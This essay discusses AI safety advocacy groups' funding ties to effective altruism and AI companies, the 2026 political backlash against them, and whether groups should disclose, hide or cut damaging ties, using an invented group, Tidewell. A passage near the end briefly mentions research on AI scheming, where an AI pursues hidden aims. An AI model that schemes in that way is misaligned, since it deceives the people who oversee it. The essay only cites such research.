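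The public became more worried about AI while officials were attacking effective altruism. Johnston cites Blue Rose Research polling in which AI gained more public attention in one week of September than in the previous year. Forlini reports a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and suggests that hostility to AI grew after the administration's campaign began. The campaign may not have caused this, since Coxon and Amodei had issued their warnings only days earlier, but it did not make the concern go away.

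Federal policy also moved somewhat towards what safety groups wanted. On 29 September, two weeks after Trump's "hoax" remarks, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Amodei had promoted this kind of outside evaluation, and critics had attacked it. The accord was voluntary, so it fell well short of the laws many groups were seeking.

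In October, the president's new AI task force held its first meeting and assigned Emil Michael to set up a way to report AI incidents. A month earlier, Michael had called the ideology behind AI safety dystopian. The decision suggests that officials can dislike a movement and still adopt policies its members support, such as incident reporting, at least when those policies suit the officials' own purposes.

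Trump's language softened as well. Reuters reported in early November that he did not mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. But later that month, Bloomberg quoted him telling foreign leaders that his administration opposed "any form of robust regulation". His softer language did not mean he supported the binding rules that safety groups want.

Opponents of regulation had expected money to give them an advantage in the midterm elections. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that by mid-October 2026 the group had spent only $28.4 million and had received no new donations in the previous quarter. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million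 donation after OpenAI staff protested, and Conway reportedly regretted donating.

Meanwhile, the safety side's campaign funds were growing. One new fund announced $4 million in spending, and in October the Anthropic-backed Public First gave another $3 million to a group supporting Scott Wiener, the legislator who wrote California's AI safety law, for Congress. Critics had attacked the connection to Anthropic in September.

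Leading the Future's largest effort was in New York, where it spent $8.2 million opposing Alex Bores, a state legislator who had championed AI safety rules. Bores lost the Democratic primary, but the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The safety side lost a committed ally but kept support for its policy in that seat. The campaign against Bores also shows that opponents can harm the safety side through spending alone, whatever they say about anyone's donors.

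Democrats won control of Congress in November, but the result was not a vote for AI safety. In a pre-election poll reported in *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), fewer than 0.5 per cent of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote. Hashim and colleagues think AI may still have mattered indirectly, by adding to worries about the economy and corruption.

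Legislators continued to propose AI laws after the election. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes an updated version of the FRONTIER Act, Representative Lori Trahan's bill to set a minimum federal standard for AI rules. The new version adds a category of catastrophic risk for AI that builds its own successors. California also unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. None of these proposals has become law, but the September attacks did not stop politicians from proposing ideas that safety groups had long supported.

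### What would opponents have done anyway?

To work out how much influence safety groups lost because of these ties, we would need to know how much they would have had with different donors. Suppose 30 of 100 congressional offices turn against Tidewell's reporting rule after a campaign like the one in September. If industry lobbying alone would have turned 25 of them, Tidewell lost only five offices because of its donor, even if all 30 mentioned the donor when explaining their decision.

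Most of the opposition in 2025 and 2026 had causes other than these ties. Leading the Future's backers wanted to discourage regulation no matter who proposed it. According to Forlini, the administration feared that regulation would help China catch up, and that a slowdown in AI development would bring down the stock market, which depended heavily on AI companies. The administration would have had both fears even if every safety group had relied on small donations from the public.

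Opponents have also used similar tactics without a donor scandal. In January 2026, more than a dozen conservative influencers attacked a bill to block sales of advanced AI chips to China. Johnston (2026), in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, found suspicious similarities between their posts and suggested that someone had coordinated them.

The timing of the September attacks also suggests that the ties were not their main cause. Politico had described most of the important connections three years earlier, so if the ties had mainly driven the attacks, we would expect attacks on this scale to have come much sooner. The threat of regulation, however, had suddenly grown after Coxon's posts reached a huge audience and the heads of the leading companies called for a slower pace.

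The ties probably did influence whom opponents attacked. METR had worked with AI companies for years without attracting much political attention. Then Amodei proposed it as a model for the evaluators who would check whether companies kept their promises, and critics began to scrutinise its staff and funding. People may overlook a researcher's friendships with company employees but object to the same friendships in an inspector. An organisation should therefore expect its existing ties to harm it more as its work becomes more official.

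The ties also have benefits, which any estimate of their net effect has to include. Horizon might not have existed without Open Philanthropy's first grant, and its fellows have now worked in both parties' offices. Many other safety groups have depended on the same donors. If Moskovitz had given his money to other causes, some of these groups might have found less controversial funders, but others would never have existed.

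The best evidence that the ties themselves did harm comes from critics who do not want to protect the industry. Legum considered Amodei's proposals too weak, Gyges feared that relying on METR would be a way to avoid real oversight, and Bak-Coleman wants evaluators to be more independent. Bak-Coleman dismisses predictions of human extinction, so safety groups might never have won that argument. But all three take the oversight of AI companies seriously and might have supported an evaluator more independent of the industry. Leading the Future, by contrast, would still have fought regulation even if METR had had different donors and staff.

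## Should an organisation disclose, hide or cut a damaging tie?

When METR disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, one critic praised its candour and then cited those ties as a reason to doubt its independence. Disclosing a damaging tie can therefore harm an organisation. But hiding a tie is usually riskier than it looks, because the risk of exposure grows over time and part of the harm falls on other groups. Cutting a tie makes sense if the tie is close and the organisation can manage without it.

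### Privacy or concealment?

In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, Habryka and OliviaJ disagreed about how open people in AI policy should be about their links to effective altruism. Habryka helps run LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish. OliviaJ had moved to Washington and earlier spent about six months at the AI company Conjecture.

OliviaJ thought some of the stigma around effective altruism was undeserved. Critics assumed that its members served billionaires' selfish interests or did not care about people, which OliviaJ considered mostly wrong. Other complaints seemed fair, including those about conflicts of interest created by ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. OliviaJ would not have minded journalists linking a policy adviser to FTX if they had also mentioned that the adviser's community had thought deeply about catastrophic AI risk. Journalists usually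 left that out, so OliviaJ sympathised with advisers who avoided the subject.

OliviaJ settled on a compromise in which advisers may keep their distance from effective altruism and not mention it. They should still answer honestly if someone asks about their ties, and should never ask others to play those ties down.

Habryka agreed that secrecy is sometimes right, as it is for dissidents under a dictatorship or gay people in a hostile society. But Habryka thought people needed a serious reason to expect unreasonable treatment, not just a belief that the critics were mistaken. Habryka objected most to effective altruists in Washington who recruited one another into important policy jobs, asked recruits to keep quiet about how well they knew each other, and punished those who talked.

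Habryka had heard this from several people in Washington but had not seen it. OliviaJ had experienced something milder. A few people in AI governance, none of them in Washington, had said they would play down their friendship with OliviaJ if anyone asked, and wanted OliviaJ to do the same. This made OliviaJ sad and frustrated, because an honest answer would then look like a betrayal.

That is a good reason to treat such requests as worse than silence. An adviser who asks a friend to hide their friendship is involving the friend in a deception, not just making a choice about their own privacy, as they would be by not mentioning it.

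Habryka also thought the FTX fraud had given the public a right to know about these relationships. Sam Bankman-Fried had been very successful at influencing regulation, and Habryka believed Bankman-Fried had been less than a year from winning rules that would have given him a virtual monopoly on an area of American derivatives trading. Habryka could not tell Bankman-Fried's methods apart from those other effective altruists were using, so outsiders had little hope of doing so.

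This argument justifies disclosing ties that could affect someone's advice, but not every personal relationship. An MP deciding whether to support a bill needs to know who pays the advocate, but rarely who the advocate is dating. But a relationship is relevant if one partner evaluates a company that the other helps to run.

### Is silence a lie?

The dialogue began as a response to a broader accusation. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture accused many people in AI safety of hiding their belief that it would be best to stop progress towards human-level AI. According to Leahy and Alfour, these people thought a stop was politically impossible, so they argued for milder policies and kept quiet about the stronger one for fear that politicians would take them less seriously.

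Leahy and Alfour called this lying. In their view, people lie whenever they hide their beliefs in a way that predictably misleads others, even if every statement they make is true. They also said it did practical harm. People had often told them they were in a minority and that most of the AI safety community did not want to stop, and AI companies used the apparent disagreement against them. Each person who stayed silent made it harder for the next one to speak.

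One critic replied that "lie" is a loaded word for what most people would call misleading or, at worst, lying by omission. The critic also defended arguing for a second-best policy. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, provided they don't pretend that $15 is what they want most.

Others denied holding the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. In the Alignment Forum's discussion of *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, one participant thought well-designed safety rules enforced by a regulator could reduce the risk of catastrophe to below 5 per cent without an immediate halt. Another compared the issue to climate change, arguing that scientists had helped by saying publicly that the danger was real, but that pressing them to endorse shrinking the economy had hurt the cause.

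A harder case is the adviser who warns officials that terrorists could use AI to make biological weapons but doesn't mention fearing an AI takeover more. A participant who had interviewed people in AI policy thought such advisers were common. The adviser isn't inventing the danger of biological weapons, and people in politics routinely leave out some of their views. But if many advisers do this, officials could badly misjudge what experts fear without being told anything false.

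OliviaJ's compromise relies on people answering direct questions truthfully, and Habryka doubted that they would. In 2023, a senator asked RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, how much risk human-level AI posed and how soon. Matheny said "I don't know", called it a difficult question, and recommended third-party safety tests and controls on computing power. Habryka thought the answer misrepresented Matheny's beliefs. Another participant thought calling "I don't know" a lie was a stretch. Habryka was guessing at what Matheny believed, and Matheny may have been uncertain.

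*On Lies and Liars*, a follow-up by one of the two original authors, defines lying as communicating anything that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker thinks. By this definition people can lie by accident. It also accepts that some lies are justified, including lies to protect one's private life from prying. The argument therefore depends again on whether a link to effective altruism is private.

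The accusers had not always favoured open criticism themselves. In *Epistemic Range of Motion and LessWrong Moderation*, habryka and Alfour say that Alfour once asked LessWrong to delete comments criticising OpenAI on a post by an OpenAI employee. Habryka recalled Conjecture saying that the comments would damage its relations with the AI companies, though OliviaJ had heard a somewhat different account from Conjecture.

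A critic also accused ControlAI, which people from Conjecture had launched, of misquoting Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei had put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at between 10 and 25 per cent, but ControlAI wrote on its banner that he gave a one in four chance of human extinction. A member of the campaign replied that ControlAI constantly checked whether its statements were true. A group that accuses others of dishonesty should expect people to check its own claims, though none of this makes Leahy and Alfour's argument wrong.

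A participant in the debate suggested a test that avoids arguing over the word "lie". Advocates need not lead with their strangest beliefs, but a listener who later learned everything they think should not be surprised. The same test can be applied to ties. Suppose the invented group Tidewell tells an MP's office that it is independent of the AI industry, and the office later learns that its main donor owns a large stake in an AI company. The office would be surprised and would rightly feel misled. Hardly anyone would mind if Tidewell had only not mentioned a conference its director once attended.

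### Did the predicted backlash come?

Habryka predicted that if people hid their ties, officials would notice that an intense group with a shared ideology had gained a lot of power in government, and would want to destroy it. Because they could not tell who belonged to the group, they would decide that "paranoia is really the only option". Habryka compared this reaction to McCarthyism.

Some events in 2026 look very similar. Officials attacked effective altruism by name in September, and the headline of Crozier's article put "independent" in quotation marks when describing groups that warned about AI. In October, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an investigation for the student-run Stanford Review, alleged a premeditated effort to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. According to Wang, the organisers worked through a "sprawling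 network" of campaign funds, philanthropic organisations, research non-profits and advocacy groups.

But Scribner reports that the administration's stated objection was that the movement's ideas about AI safety would put America at risk of falling behind China. That objection did not depend on hidden ties, and Politico had reported many of those ties three years earlier. Secrecy may still have made it easier to believe in a coordinated network.

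Critics on other sides objected to effective altruism's wealth and beliefs. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), published in the New Republic, argued that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argued that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI. Disclosing ties would not have answered either objection, and it would have given Williams more evidence.

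The reaction was also milder than McCarthyism. Congress can investigate a network of donors and non-profits. *Singham-linked nonprofits fight House subpoenas* (Dorgan, 2026) describes a House committee that subpoenaed organisations linked to the businessman Neville Roy Singham, two of which accused it of a McCarthy-era witch hunt. No similar subpoenas to AI safety groups appear to be public. Donors had not retreated either. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported a surge of spending a month after the September attacks.

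Habryka was right to expect hostility towards the whole network, but the calls for a slowdown probably provoked it more than the exposure of hidden ties did. Earlier experience also suggests that organisations can survive exposure. In 2023, OliviaJ thought Politico's articles had so far interfered very little with people's work, and hoped this would persuade others to be more open.

### When does hiding pay?

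Suppose Tidewell is deciding whether to disclose its donor's stake in an AI company to the offices it briefs. If it discloses the stake, it loses 10 units of standing. If it hides the stake and a journalist exposes it, Tidewell loses 40, because the offices then object to the concealment as well as the stake. If the chance of exposure is *p*, the expected loss from hiding is 40*p*, which is less than 10 only if *p* is below 25 per cent.

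Now suppose that five allied groups would also lose 6 units each if the tie were exposed, because offices would wonder what those groups were hiding. The total loss from exposure is then 70, so hiding is better for the six groups together only if *p* is below about 14 per cent. At 20 per cent, Tidewell loses 8 on average by hiding, which it still prefers to losing 10. But its allies together lose another 6 on average, which brings the total to 14.

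These numbers are illustrative, and real groups can only guess at theirs. Disclosure could also hurt the allies. If each lost 1 unit, the total loss from disclosure would be 15 units, and hiding the tie would be better for the groups as a whole as long as *p* was below 21 per cent.

The risk of exposure also increases with time and with the number of people who know. A 5 per cent chance each year becomes 18.5 per cent over four years and 26.5 per cent over six. If twenty people know a secret and each has a 1 per cent chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is 18 per cent. Asking friends and colleagues to hide a tie is therefore risky as well as unfair to them.

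Staying silent until asked may be less risky than actively hiding a tie. If an office discovered a tie that Tidewell had never denied, Tidewell might lose only 15 units. It would then expect to lose less by staying silent than by disclosing, unless discovery was more than two thirds likely. This supports OliviaJ's compromise for minor ties. The case for silence is much weaker when a main donor has a stake in an AI company, because an office would expect an AI safety group to mention that without being asked.

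A group may underestimate the risks of hiding a tie. Habryka pointed out that concealment can hide the problems it causes, because those involved have a reason to cover them up. The group then hears about few failures until one becomes public. The calculation also leaves out ethics, since it would justify deception whenever exposure is unlikely enough. Leahy and Alfour would reject that reasoning, and many offices would hold it against any group they caught using it.

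Some groups have promised not to disclose their ties. Habryka considered publishing a detailed account of effective altruists' work in Washington, naming people and organisations, but had agreed to keep many secrets. Habryka also expected to make enemies and worried about exposing people who had good reasons for privacy. A new organisation can avoid much of this difficulty by telling donors and partners at the start which facts it will publish.

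### Cutting a tie

In June 2024, people argued over the guests at Manifest, a prediction-market festival in Berkeley. The Guardian criticised it for hosting speakers with links to eugenics and racist ideas. One guest was Richard Hanania, a political writer who had disavowed racist articles he once published under a pseudonym. The organisers reported, however, that attendees rated the festival 9 out of 10 on average.

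*My Experience at the Controversial Manifest 2024*, an attendee's review, objected to some details in the Guardian's article but agreed that the event had given a platform to many objectionable people. TracingWoodgrains, a pseudonymous writer, replied that the article was a smear by people who had read a guest list but had not attended, and that critics inside the community were helping to make the event controversial by calling it that.

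The argument continued among effective altruists. Some feared bad press or thought such guests would make others feel unwelcome. Others thought excluding people for their views would harm the search for truth, or that nobody should tell the organisers whom to invite. One critic, who said they would happily talk to people with almost any opinion, objected to the organisers first listing Hanania as a speaker and then making him a special guest. The critic doubted there would have been much of a row if he had just bought a ticket.

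That distinction is useful for a group that has to persuade officials. Attending the same event is weak evidence that two people agree, and a group that barred its staff from any gathering with an offensive guest would lose contacts and information for little benefit. Sponsoring the event or sharing a stage with the guest is a closer tie and gives journalists a logo or photograph to print. Tidewell could let its staff attend in their own time but keep its name off the programme.

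Other organisations need not make the same decision as Tidewell. A festival of ideas can reasonably host speakers whom a lobbying group would avoid, because it doesn't need an MP to appear beside it. And if one hostile article is enough to get a guest removed, opponents have a reason to write more of them. But an MP whose constituents include people a speaker has insulted may have good reasons to stay away, regardless of press coverage. Nobody has shown that any AI safety group lost a meeting because of Manifest.

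A grant is harder to explain than a guest list because the funder chooses the recipient. In January 2023, the Swedish magazine Expo reported that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns on the risks of AI and other technologies, had offered $100,000 to a foundation connected with Nya Dagbladet, a far-right news site. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, had signed the letter of intent. FLI said it had rejected the grant after further checks and had paid nothing.

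FLI had ended the tie, but the public learned of the offer from a critic before hearing FLI's explanation. If FLI had checked the recipient before signing, it would have had nothing to explain. FLI still organised that year's best-known open letter on AI, published two months later. The letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems and attracted more than 30,000 signatures.

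Large funders also cut ties to protect themselves. In 2024, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna stopped funding several causes, and Moskovitz told effective altruists online that grants use up a funder's attention and reputation as well as its money. This is a reasonable concern for a funder whose name appears in stories about everyone it supports. But if one foundation supplies most of a field's money, a cause it drops as embarrassing may struggle to find another donor, however useful the work is.

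A group that depends on a damaging donor has to compare the harm to its reputation with the loss of staff. In an earlier example, Tidewell wrote to 100 offices and won 15 supporters, but fewer than 10 after a scandal at its donor. Suppose the donor pays two of Tidewell's four staff, so that giving up the money would halve the number of offices it can contact. Even if its reputation fully recovered, Tidewell would then win only 7.5 supporters on average, so it does better to keep the donor. If the donor pays only one of the four, Tidewell could still contact 75 offices without the money and win about 11 supporters, so it should give the money up.

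Even that may be too optimistic, because after Tidewell cuts the tie, a journalist can still report that the donor paid for its first two years. Cutting the tie will look more sincere if Tidewell does it before a scandal and explains why, since any organisation would want to cut it after one.

### What the remedies cost

Publishing a list of donors is the easiest remedy. An office can see who pays, and a journalist has nothing to reveal. But the list also gives opponents targets, and some donors will insist on anonymity. Donors' names may also be too little information. If Tidewell lists a foundation but not the foundation's shares in an AI company, it has left out what the office would most want to know.

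Finding more donors would reduce a group's dependence on any one of them. In *The Flood*, Leicht makes a related argument about the whole field. Leicht expects many AI company employees to become rich when their companies go public and to spend money on AI policy. If that money all goes to a few similar organisations, opponents can easily describe and attack them as a single cluster. With more varied organisations, a conservative candidate could talk to one that shared their politics, and a left-wing candidate to one with no links to AI companies.

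Leicht gives the example of the Great American AI Act, a draft bill from a Democrat and a Republican. It would have turned the most ambitious state safety laws into federal law and, in exchange, overridden many other state laws on AI. Prominent safety groups rejected the exchange, and one ran advertisements against the Democrat, Lori Trahan. Leicht liked the draft and admits to some bias. The broader worry is that politicians who care about safety but disagree with the main groups on other matters will decide to stay out of the subject.

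Leicht's opponents could argue that donors should keep their money together and fund one strategy that suits unions and child safety groups, because Democrats are the most likely to regulate technology and cannot win without those allies. Separate organisations would also fight one another. Leicht accepts that drawback because nobody yet knows which safety policy is best, and thinks extra money achieves little once a group has enough to be heard. Leicht points out that even $19 million in support of Alex Bores did not win the New York primary.

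The donors Leicht describes would have different opinions, but most of their wealth would come from the same few companies. A group with fifty such donors could survive losing any one of them and still depend on the AI industry's success. So having many donors is no substitute for limiting money from people with a stake in AI.

Such limits can be expensive. Suppose Tidewell has a budget of $1 million, of which $600,000 comes from donors with large holdings in AI companies. If it caps their share at 20 per cent, it can accept only $100,000 from them alongside the $400,000 from others, so its budget falls by half until it finds new donors. A ban on direct payments from AI companies would cost Tidewell nothing, but it would not limit funding from donors with holdings in those companies.

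Conflict-of-interest rules cover the ties of staff as well as those of donors. Transformer reports that it is hard to find a safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without close friends or partners in their own office or at a leading AI company. A rule that disqualified everyone with such a tie would leave few experts. A narrower rule could require staff to declare their ties and stay out of work on any company they have ties to. In a four-person group, even that rule could exclude the only person who understands the company's models from work on it.

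Outside review helps with a different problem, whether the group's claims are right. Transformer cites a paper warning that research on scheming, in which an AI pursues hidden aims, could repeat the mistakes of scientists who once thought they had taught apes language. Much of the work comes from a small, close community that already expected AI to be dangerous, so its members may be too quick to see evidence of danger. Outside reviewers would be more likely to notice such mistakes.

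But academic review is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. It is also uneven in quality, as overworked reviewers increasingly pass papers to ChatGPT. A policy briefing doesn't need journal review. Tidewell could ask two outsiders, one of them a sceptic, to check a short briefing within a week, and could print any objections it had not resolved. The check would take some time, and Tidewell would sometimes have to drop a striking claim.

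### Does guarding reputation make groups timid?

A group that worries constantly about embarrassment may stop saying what it thinks. But the policy interviewer in the Alignment Forum discussion found that almost all established advocates in Washington were somewhat worried about newcomers "poisoning the well". In the interviewer's example, young advocates meet congressional staffers, reveal that they don't understand Congress and propose a licensing system for AI. The staffers politely dismiss them. Six months later, a more experienced group proposes something similar and finds that staffers already associate the idea with amateurs.

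The interviewer thought this effect was real, but also that fear of it could lead experienced advocates to pressure newcomers to sound like everyone else. If every group stays within what officials already find acceptable, officials' views will never change. One interviewee instead wanted a new group to choose its message without consulting the established ones.

A group that tries to avoid everything that might make it look odd risks becoming timid. The risk is much smaller if the group concentrates on accuracy and honesty about its ties. ControlAI got parliamentarians to sign a statement about extinction, which shows that a group can be frank about an alarming belief and still get support. A group that has disclosed its funding may even find it easier to be blunt, because it has less to fear from a hostile article.

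A harder objection is that reputation favours insiders. Leicht says people in Washington will be suspicious of any new group that spends heavily without a track record. To earn trust, such a group needs time in the city, senior staff whom people there already respect, and carefully tested messages. An established group has all of these, even if its ideas are worse. Strict disclosure and conflict-of-interest rules also put small organisations at a disadvantage, because they add paperwork that only a large organisation can hand to a lawyer.

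Private reputations disadvantage newcomers because insiders share them by word of mouth. OliviaJ believed that most people in the community knew Conjecture had a poor reputation. But the warnings OliviaJ received before joining were vague and didn't seem very different from what people might say about other organisations. OliviaJ later wished that people had explained their concerns more explicitly.

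Publishing specific criticisms would help outsiders and let the accused group answer, but it would also start arguments. OliviaJ and Habryka both disliked the community's recent public disputes, and OliviaJ thought good points had become mixed up with personal grudges. Funders could avoid some of these arguments by giving their reasons directly to the groups they reject. The Center for AI Policy never received a specific criticism from the funders that turned it down, so it could not correct a mistaken rumour or fix a real fault before its money ran out.
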